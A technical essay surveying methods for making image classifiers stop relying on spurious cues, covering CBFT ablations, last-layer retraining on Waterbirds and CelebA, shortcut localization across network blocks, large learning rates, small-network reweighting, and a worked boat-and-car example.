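On Dominoes, CBFT nearly removed reliance on the clothing, but accuracy often fell when the clothing was random. With clothing in 70% of the original images, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 59.2%. Part of this drop may be because the images were unfamiliar. A network trained from scratch on the clean photographs, which had no clothing, fell from 48.5% to 31% accuracy when clothing was added, whether or not it matched the photograph.

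CBFT also had more information than the other methods in this comparison. It used all 47,500 original images and the 2,500 clean ones, while the others used only the clean ones. In the 60% condition, 19,000 of the original images had no box. If you could identify these images, you could fine-tune on them too, and if you could edit the box, you could randomise it. A fair test would compare CBFT with these simpler uses of the same data.

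### Which terms matter

Lubana and colleagues ran CBFT without the barrier term and then without the matching term to see what each contributes. The table shows their results when 80% of the original images contained the cue. I have added medium-rate fine-tuning, which roughly corresponds to leaving out both terms.

| Dataset | Terms added to the clean loss | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomised | Image randomised |
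|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neither | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| | Matching only | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| | Barrier only | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.72 |
| | Both | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Neither | 33.6 | 99.0 | 11.4 | 90.5 |
| | Matching only | 34.6 | 99.9 | 11.3 | 95.1 |
| | Barrier only | 34.1 | 70.2 | 23.5 | 36.7 |
| | Both | 34.6 | 69.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| Dominoes | Neither | 74.1 | 95.7 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
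| | Matching only | 74.5 | 93.3 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
| | Barrier only | 71.3 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 6.92 |
| | Both | 70.8 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 11.9 |

Lubana and colleagues conclude that a network can't break its reliance on the cue without the barrier term. That fits the CIFAR-100 results, where matching alone achieved nothing. But on the other two datasets, matching alone removed more than half of the reliance that remained after ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the barrier term alone did almost as well as both terms together.

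The matching term was essential on Dominoes. With only the barrier term, accuracy fell to about 20% on images with clothing. Lubana and colleagues attribute this to the network's ability to become anti-correlated with the cue, meaning it avoids the class the cue indicates. This may be part of the cause, since the score of 6.92% with random photographs is slightly below chance. But accuracy was nearly the same with matching and random clothing, so the main problem seems to be that the network failed on images with any clothing at all. The barrier term could easily cause this, since it rewards high loss on the original images.

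They also take CBFT's success as support for their conjecture, but I think this support is weak, because the barrier term directly changes the network's behaviour on the original images and because matching alone often helped. Measuring the barriers after each version of the method, and checking whether they predict which networks ignore the cue, would be more informative. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes the link between barriers and mechanisms as a conjecture.

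All these tests used planted cues. Lubana and colleagues leave natural images to future work, and it seems that no one has since published a test of CBFT on them. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) presents CBFT as a way to make a model rely on invariant relationships by changing few parameters, but the formula does not limit how many weights change. Tests on three artificial datasets are also not enough to recommend the method for general use.

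### Last-layer retraining on photographs

Last-layer retraining did poorly in the box experiment, but there is much better evidence that it works on photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the useful features too, but that its last layer gives them too little weight.

In one experiment, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was trained on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. Its accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background it classified least accurately, was 38.4%. This rose to 94% when the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but the background usually outweighed them in its predictions.

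In the standard version of Waterbirds, 95% of the backgrounds match the type of bird. The last layer was retrained on held-out images with equal numbers from every group, using a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The final weights were the average from ten retrainings, each on a different random balanced subset. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

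Average accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by about four points on both datasets. Some loss is expected, because the shortcut helps on the common groups.

Much of the difference from the box experiment probably comes from what was in the small dataset used for retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the background in the images but balanced it across the labels, so relying on it led to errors. The clean images in the box experiment had no boxes, so the new last layer could not learn from them to ignore boxes. The poor results in that experiment are evidence against retraining on images that lack the cue, but they provide little evidence about retraining on balanced images.

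The method also fails if the earlier layers haven't learned the useful features well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. A new last layer recovered good accuracy on the photographs when the digit predicted the label in 99% of training images, but not when the digit always predicted it.

A bias toward texture was also harder to change. On images with conflicting shape and texture, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.0% to 65.1%.

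### Where a shortcut sits in the network

If a shortcut were confined to a few layers, you could retrain only those layers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested this idea on four types of image network. They divided each network into six blocks, the last of which was the final layer. They then trained some blocks on data with a shortcut and the others on "clean" data, in which the shortcut cue was present but didn't predict the label.

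They trained the blocks in parallel, so that each could adapt to its neighbours throughout training. They then measured the error on clean test images. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, with a background that almost always matched in the shortcut data, their figures imply the following:

| Blocks trained on clean data | Error on clean test images |
|---|---|
| None | 18.2% |
| Final layer | About 7.5% |
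| Final layer and the block before it | About 2.9% |
| All | 2.1% |

Training only the final layer on clean data removed about two thirds of the extra error in this case. Across the four network types and three datasets, with shortcuts this common, it removed 67% to 88%. This helps explain why last-layer retraining can work well with balanced data, and why it often leaves some reliance on the shortcut.

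In the reverse experiment, all the earlier blocks learned from clean data and only the final layer learned from shortcut data. Almost none of the extra error appeared on CIFAR-10 or Waterbirds, but up to 17.5% of it appeared on CelebA. So the final layer does most of its harm when the earlier blocks have already learned to represent the cue.

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that earlier blocks mainly encode the shortcut, while later blocks mainly lose the useful features. No single block accounted for the whole effect, and the blocks that encoded the shortcut varied. When the shortcut was a digit added to the corner of CIFAR-10 images, they were mostly the second and third blocks in a vision transformer but the fourth in VGG-11. When it was gender on CelebA, the fifth block mattered most in all four networks.

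A sensible approach is to retrain the final layer first, because this takes little compute, and then to retrain the block before it as well if the counterfactual tests still show a problem. A small dataset probably won't give the full gains in the table, because Tsoy and Konstantinov trained on clean data throughout and had as much clean data as shortcut data.

They also tried changing the learning rate in particular blocks, or freezing every block except one. Their measurements of where the shortcut was in the network helped predict which changes would work, but the formulas explained only about a third to a half of the variation in the results. They therefore advise choosing the layers separately for each dataset and type of network.

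### Counterexamples, trigger removal and a second network

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) adds evidence that conflict inputs can weaken a shortcut. It studied CIFAR-10 classifiers that had learned to rely on a small patch associated with cars. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of their predictions before further training with correctly labelled counterexamples and about 10.1% afterwards. Some of the reliance remained, since the patch changed only 1.2% of predictions in comparable classifiers that had never learned the shortcut. Accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5% after the further training.

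If you don't know exactly what the cue looks like, you may be able to reconstruct it from the network. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) does this for backdoors, which are patterns planted in the training data to trigger a particular answer. It searches for a small pattern that makes the network give that answer when added to clean images. It then trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, so that the network gives the correct answer when the pattern is present.

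For triggers spread across the whole image, the same paper mostly relies on ordinary fine-tuning with clean images. These triggers activate many of the same features as clean images, so fine-tuning can suppress them. This fits the earlier explanation of why the box often survives fine-tuning. However, one type of full-image trigger was hard to remove.

Another option is to use a second network as a guide. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a network to imitate the intermediate layers of a specialist "teacher" network. The teacher can pass on its own shortcuts, so the paper advises first removing the most easily identifiable ones from the teacher's training data.

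### Checking for other shortcuts

A network that stops using one shortcut may start using another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to test for this. The network must classify a car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup truck. Each picture also has a city or country background and a second object typical of one of the two, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently.

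They then used labels for the background, but not for the object, to try to remove the background shortcut. The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, when one or both cues conflicted with the car.

| Method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
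| Training the whole network on a balanced subset | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |

Training on a subset with balanced backgrounds removed the background shortcut, but it more than tripled the drop in accuracy when the object conflicted with the label. The object still predicts the label 95% of the time after the backgrounds are balanced, so it becomes the best remaining shortcut, much as scale replaced colour on DSprites. Last-layer retraining changed the network's reliance on both shortcuts less.

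Ordinary training lost 14.6 points when one cue conflicted, 11.3 when the other did, and 68.5 when both did, so testing each cue separately would have badly underestimated the problem.

Li and colleagues report similar trade-offs on ImageNet. They found that many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Retraining the last layer to rely less on texture increased the watermark's effect on carton images from 30 to 36 percentage points. With only 50 validation images per class, that increase is three images, so UrbanCars provides much better evidence.

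*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes editing the training images to change each known shortcut and training a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another classifier then sets the weight of each layer. On UrbanCars, this reduced the accuracy drop to 5.9 points when both cues conflicted with the label. The paper's supplement reports a drop of 43.3 points when the earlier layers stayed frozen, so changing only the last layers was far from enough to remove both shortcuts.

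CBFT could have the same problem with other shortcuts. Its matching term compares the original images with the clean ones, so it doesn't penalize the network for using a cue that appears in both. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the photograph's own background was one such cue, and none of the four tests separates it from the object. Networks trained with CBFT may therefore have come to rely partly on the background instead of the box.

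After changing a network's mechanism, it is worth running these checks:

1. Repeat all four tests for the cue you tried to remove, and compare the results with those of the original network.
2. Test every other cue you can list, including ones the original network seemed to ignore, and then test them in combination.
3. If you used counterexamples, train another copy on the same images and labels without the cue. *Stable but Wrong* includes a control of this kind, which helps separate the effect of the counterexamples from that of extra training.
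4. If reliance on another cue has grown, balance both cues in the small dataset and train again.

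## How to train again so that the better mechanism wins

You can move a trained network away from a cue only if you know what the cue is and the network has at least partly learned the features you want instead. If either condition fails, the alternative is to train a new network. Simplicity bias usually leads a new network trained the same way to the same shortcut, so the training has to change.

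### Larger steps from the start

The change that requires the least knowledge is a higher learning rate. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained networks at many rates on data that combined an easy spurious cue with a harder reliable one. Four of their datasets have ten classes:

- Colored MNIST: handwritten digits whose colour matches the label in 97.5% of training images.
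- Double MNIST: the digit to be recognised sits next to a second digit, which matches it 97.5% of the time.
- MNIST-CIFAR: a CIFAR-10 photograph joined to a digit that matches its class 90% of the time.
- Corrupted CIFAR-10: photographs with a type of visual distortion that matches the class 90% of the time.

You train several networks from random weights, each at a higher constant learning rate than the last, until each gets every training image right. You stop raising the rate when training breaks down. You then compare the networks on images where the cue doesn't predict the label. You can train the networks without knowing the cue, but you need some of these images to choose the best rate.

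The table shows accuracy on such images at the worst and best learning rates.

| Network | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7 to 76.1 | 69.3 to 72.5 | 35.2 to 35.4 | 46.9 to 51.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3 to 91.5 | 85.4 to 95.6 | 26.2 to 47.5 | 35.2 to 47.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7 to 86.4 | 42.0 to 95.7 | 23.3 to 34.4 | 36.3 to 45.5 |
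| Wide ResNet-101 | 61.6 to 85.3 | 43.1 to 96.1 | 24.9 to 33.5 | 37.8 to 47.2 |

Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the learning rate matters more in more expressive networks. On Colored MNIST, accuracy at the best and worst rates differed by 3 points for the fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. But on both datasets with photographs, ResNet-18 gained more than the two larger networks. The large gains come mostly from very poor results at the worst rate, and ResNet-50 at its best rate was still less accurate than ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST. The comparison between sizes is rough because the range of rates differed between networks and the fully connected network had more conflict images on the last two datasets.

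The effect was smaller on real photographs. For a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 40.9% at the worst rate and 48.2% at the best.

Tuning other training settings can help nearly as much as tuning the learning rate. With ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, the best accuracy from tuning the learning rate was 92.2%. Tuning the batch size, momentum, a penalty on large weights or the loss function instead gave between 89.7% and 91.8%. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on large weights gave 94.3%.

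### Why confident errors help

A network that has just learned the easy cue gets the matching images right and the conflict images wrong. A high learning rate makes its weights and outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confident in its answers to both kinds of image. Cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily and confident correct answers hardly at all, so the conflict images come to dominate training.

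For a two-class network that follows the cue, let k be the amount by which the output for the class it picks exceeds the other. The loss is log(1 + e^(−k)) on a matching image and log(1 + e^k) on a conflict image. Here is what happens in a batch of 100 images, 10 of them in conflict:

| k | Loss per matching image | Loss per conflict image | Conflict images' share of the loss | Their share of the gradient at the output |
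|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 32% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 87% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 99% | 94% |

Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that the ratio of the two losses grows roughly as k·e^(αk), where α depends on the network's margin on the matching images. They argue that the resulting large updates break up the parts of the network that follow the cue. At a low learning rate, the network can keep those parts and memorise the exceptions.

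In the ResNet-18 experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, accuracy on the unbiased test images correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflict images during training. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the learning rate could affect each separately. A better test would keep the learning rate fixed and change only the scale of the outputs. Barsbey and colleagues say their account is far from complete.

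Puli and colleagues had suggested that large learning rates might work by making the margins more equal. If so, the average losses on matching and conflict images should be closer at high rates. On Colored MNIST and Double MNIST they were closer at low rates, although on Colored MNIST the difference was small.

The high learning rate matters mainly at the start of training. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept almost all of the benefit when its learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.001 by step 1,000, which is two passes through the data with batches of 100.

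If the cue matches the label in every training image, there are no confident errors to learn from, so this mechanism can't work. All the datasets with a known spurious cue contained images where the cue conflicted with the label. The earlier result, that a large learning rate removed reliance on the box during fine-tuning, needs a different explanation because the new images had no boxes.

### Breaking the correlation in the data

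If you know the cue and can edit it, you can remove its correlation with the label before training. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, measured how much this helps. They laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph, varied how often the texture matched the class, and tested the networks on photographs with the wrong texture.

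One set of experiments trained a simple classifier on seven fixed sets of image features, six of them from pretrained networks. The other trained two whole networks, then trained them further on images in which the texture was a strong shortcut. The second column of the table shows how much information the texture provides about the label, calculated from the match rate. The other columns show accuracy on conflict images.

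| Texture matches label | Bits of information | Fixed features | Whole network, first stage | Whole network, one further pass with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0 | 56.9 | 30.5 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 55.2 | 24.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 50.8 | 15.4 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 1.72 | 44.9 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100%, degraded images | 3.32 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

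With fixed features, most of the benefit remained even when the texture matched 75% of the time. When the whole network was trained, the correlation had to be much weaker, probably because the network also had to learn to recognise the objects.

Degrading the images was not a substitute for breaking the correlation between texture and label. The degraded texture still predicted the label perfectly, and the object became harder to recognise. When Park and colleagues removed the texture at test time, classifiers trained on degraded images scored 12.9%, barely above chance, while those trained with random textures scored 65.9%. Low accuracy on ordinary images doesn't explain the difference. With features from one vision transformer, training on degraded images and training with a 50% match gave almost the same accuracy on matching images (89.1% and 89.4%), but on conflict images accuracy was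 3.7% after training on degraded images and 72.5% after training with a 50% match.

This is consistent with the results of Hermann and colleagues, who reduced reliance on the background in Waterbirds by covering part of it or removing its colour. Those changes made only the background harder to use. Blurring the whole picture may instead increase reliance on the background, since large patches of colour survive blurring better than the details of an object.

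The last column shows how quickly the benefit can disappear. After one further pass with the shortcut, the networks that had started with random textures scored 4.7% on conflict images, and after 48 passes they scored zero. But in a simpler task with four shapes and four textures, starting with random textures raised a small network's accuracy on conflict images from 5.6% to 81.2%. Since you can't count on that result, it is safer to keep the cue random in every later stage, including fine-tuning by whoever uses the network next.

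All these textures were artificial. With a natural cue, the hard part is finding it and changing it without changing anything else.

### A small network as a shortcut detector

Suppose you don't know the cue but suspect that there is one. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, proposed using a network too small to learn anything but simple cues. Their method has four steps:

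1. Train the small network on the original data. Theirs had a single convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a classification layer.
2. For each training image, record the probability p that the small network gives to the correct label.
3. Give the image a weight of 1 − p, and divide by the total weight of the batch.
4. Train the large network from random weights, multiplying each image's loss by its weight.

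An image that the small network classifies correctly with 99% confidence gets a weight of 0.01, while one at 60% gets 0.4 and so counts forty times as much.

The tests covered all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a shortcut added to 30% of the images. The shortcut was either a three-pixel line, red for one class and blue for the other, or a faint noise pattern. Weights from the small network separated images with the line from the rest with 91.5% accuracy. Weights from a ResNet-56 reached only 70.0%, the same score as labeling every image as having no line. The ResNet-56 had learned both kinds of image too well for its confidence to distinguish them.

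After training with the small network's weights, the large network was almost equally accurate whether the shortcut agreed with the label, disagreed with it or was absent. Ordinary training gave much lower accuracy when the shortcut disagreed.

A high score from the small network can also be a sign that the task has an easy solution, which may fail on other data. After training on one coloured version of MNIST, a linear classifier scored 97.0% on it and a ResNet-56 scored 99.9%, but on ordinary grey digits they scored only 61.7% and 38.4%. However, a high score may only mean that the task is easy, since the same linear classifier scored 90.8% when trained and tested on ordinary MNIST.

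The method depends on choosing the right size for the small network, and Dagaev and colleagues know of no procedure that guarantees this. They found less benefit on easy pairs, such as frogs and ships, possibly because the small network had begun to learn the objects. The method also treats any easy cue as a likely shortcut. If shape is the easier cue and the shortcut is subtle, it reduces the weight of the wrong images.

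Researchers had already used the idea of learning from a weaker or biased network. Nam and colleagues' *Learning from Failure* (2020) used a full-sized network for this, and others had applied similar methods to text. Later methods, such as Liu and colleagues' *Just Train Twice* (2021), repeat the examples that a first network gets wrong. Yunis objects that this ignores what a network could still learn from the correctly classified examples. If the shortcut predicts every training label, the first network makes no mistakes and there is nothing to repeat. If it makes few mistakes, training mostly on them can introduce new shortcuts.

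These methods also assume that the first network will follow the shortcut. At a high learning rate it may not, and its mistakes will then be a poor guide to which images conflict with the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues describe a high rate as an implicit form of the same reweighting and recommend it as a baseline for new methods. Trying a high rate first is reasonable, since it takes one stage of training and no second network.

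### Barring a network from earlier solutions

A perfect shortcut leaves no conflict images to give more weight to. You can still train several networks in sequence and prevent each from repeating what the earlier ones did. Yunis tried this on the data from Shah and colleagues in which a digit and a photograph of a car or truck both predict the label perfectly:

1. Train a network until it converges.
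2. For each weight matrix, find the three input directions to which it responds most strongly, using a singular value decomposition, which ranks a matrix's directions by how much it stretches them.
3. Start a new network. At every training step, remove those directions from its weights and gradients.
4. Add the new network's three strongest directions to the barred list and repeat.

Step 3 replaces each gradient G with G·(I − V·Vᵀ), where the columns of the matrix V are the barred directions and I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose the model is w1·x1 + w2·x2 and both inputs equal the target. If the first network has weights (1, 0), that direction is barred and the next network can use only x2.

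The first networks, which had four layers, relied entirely on the digit. Swapping the digits raised the error rate to almost 100%, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. In late rounds, swapping the photographs produced an error rate above 60%, so those networks depended on the photographs. The procedure used no information about which half of the picture was the shortcut. The later networks were less accurate on ordinary test images, because cars and trucks are harder to tell apart than the digits 0 and 1.

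The method stopped helping on larger networks. Yunis trained sets of ten ResNet-18 networks on ten ImageNet classes, then trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 on each set's combined features. This test measures whether the features are useful for a new task, not whether the networks ignore a particular shortcut.

| Networks | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| One network, four times as wide | 25.1% |
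| Ten ordinary networks | 29.8% |
| Ten networks with barred directions | 30.4% |
| Ten networks with a similarity penalty | 35.7% |

The barred networks were no more varied internally than the ordinary ones, probably because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Beyond the first layer, a direction is a combination of hidden units, so a network can satisfy the rule by computing a barred feature with different units, without learning anything new.

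The similarity penalty avoids that problem. For a batch of images, it compares how similarly the new network and an earlier one represent each pair of images, and raises the loss when the two patterns of similarity match. Reordering the units doesn't change these patterns. The penalty clearly improved on ordinary sets here.

The penalty gave no gain for language models. Yunis trained sets of six networks on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. An ordinary set had a loss of 7.68, and sets trained with five versions of the penalty had losses between 7.69 and 7.72. The penalty made the networks' internal representations look different, but their predictions stayed much the same. Penalising similar outputs, or giving more weight to words that earlier models found hard, gave losses of 7.65 to 7.69, none of which was a significant improvement.

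Morwani and colleagues had used a simpler projection in 2023 for networks with one hidden layer. They took the main directions in the first layer's weights, removed them from the inputs and trained a second network on what remained. They proved that the second network can't use the simple input for the kind of data in their theorem.

On Waterbirds, they compared two networks by taking the one with fewer errors and measuring the share of its errors that the other did not make. This was 2.9% for two independently trained networks and 14.5% with the projection, so even the projected pair shared most of their mistakes. Averaging the two networks' outputs improved robustness to random noise in the features. They did not test whether the pair relied less on the background, and robustness to noise is poor evidence of that.

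### Why variety needs outside information

Even with a perfectly varied set of networks, you still have to choose between them. The XOR networks A and B both fit all the training data, and averaging them gives 0.5 at the point where they disagree, which is neither network's answer. Voting has a similar problem, because if seven of ten networks classify by the background, the majority will call a boat on a road a car.

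The networks' confidence can't show which mechanism is better either, because a network can be very confident in a shortcut. When Yunis weighted language models by their uncertainty, the loss was 7.69. Weighting them by how much they disagreed with the rest of the set gave 7.67, and equal weights gave 7.68. A prediction that differs from the others may be a correct alternative or a mistake, and nothing in the set shows which.

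The missing information has to come from labelled conflict inputs or from someone who knows which cues should matter. A few labelled inputs may be enough. Suppose one network always follows the digit and another follows the photograph, recognising 70% of cars and trucks. On images where the two cues conflict, the first is always wrong. If the second network's errors are independent, the chance that it is also wrong on five such images in a row is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Five labelled images would nearly always identify the better network, but only because the two differ so much. Choosing between two networks that both rely partly on the shortcut takes hundreds of labelled images.

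### A worked choice between moving and retraining

Suppose your boat-and-car classifier is a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 40,000 photographs, with another 10,000 held out. The background matches the object in 95% of each set, which leaves 2,000 conflict photographs in the training set and 500 in the held-out set.

**If you know that the background is the problem and can label it**, the first step is to move the network. You can combine the 500 held-out conflict photographs with 500 matching ones, balanced between boats and cars, then retrain the last layer on 600 of these and test it on the other 400. Last-layer retraining worked well on Waterbirds, which has the same 95% match rate. Held-out photographs are better for this because the network may have memorised the conflict photographs in its training set.

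If accuracy on the conflict photographs stays low, the next step is to test the network on boats and cars against plain grey. High accuracy there means the network has learned the objects, so it is worth retraining the block before the last layer too. Low accuracy means there is little to recover, so it is better to go back to the ImageNet weights and train again on all 40,000 photographs, with the backgrounds swapped at random both then and in any later fine-tuning.

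**If you know the cue but have only 2,500 photographs without it,** such as catalogue photographs of boats and cars on plain backgrounds, training from scratch is a poor choice, as it was in the box experiment. But you can paste the boats and cars onto both water and roads, which gives you balanced data for last-layer retraining. If you can't edit the images, CBFT is worth trying.

**If you only know that the classifier fails in use**, you can collect and label a few hundred photographs from the place where it fails, then train new networks at several learning rates and compare them on these photographs. A high rate can help because the training set contains 2,000 conflict photographs, even though you can't identify them. With 200 test photographs, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gain like the 23 points on Colored MNIST but too large to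 detect one of 3 points. It also helps to train a very small network and look at the photographs it classifies most easily. If most of them show boats on open water, you have probably found the cue and can use the first approach.

A high learning rate and reweighting both depend on conflict photographs, such as boats on land. If every boat in the training set were on water, you would need to edit the backgrounds, collect new photographs, or train varied networks and choose between them using photographs from the setting where the network will be used.

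Network size mainly affects the cost. A small network is cheap to retrain, so there is little reason to work on moving it, though a higher learning rate may not help much. If a network is too expensive to retrain in full, it makes more sense to spend the money on a few hundred more labelled conflict photographs and retrain only the last layers.
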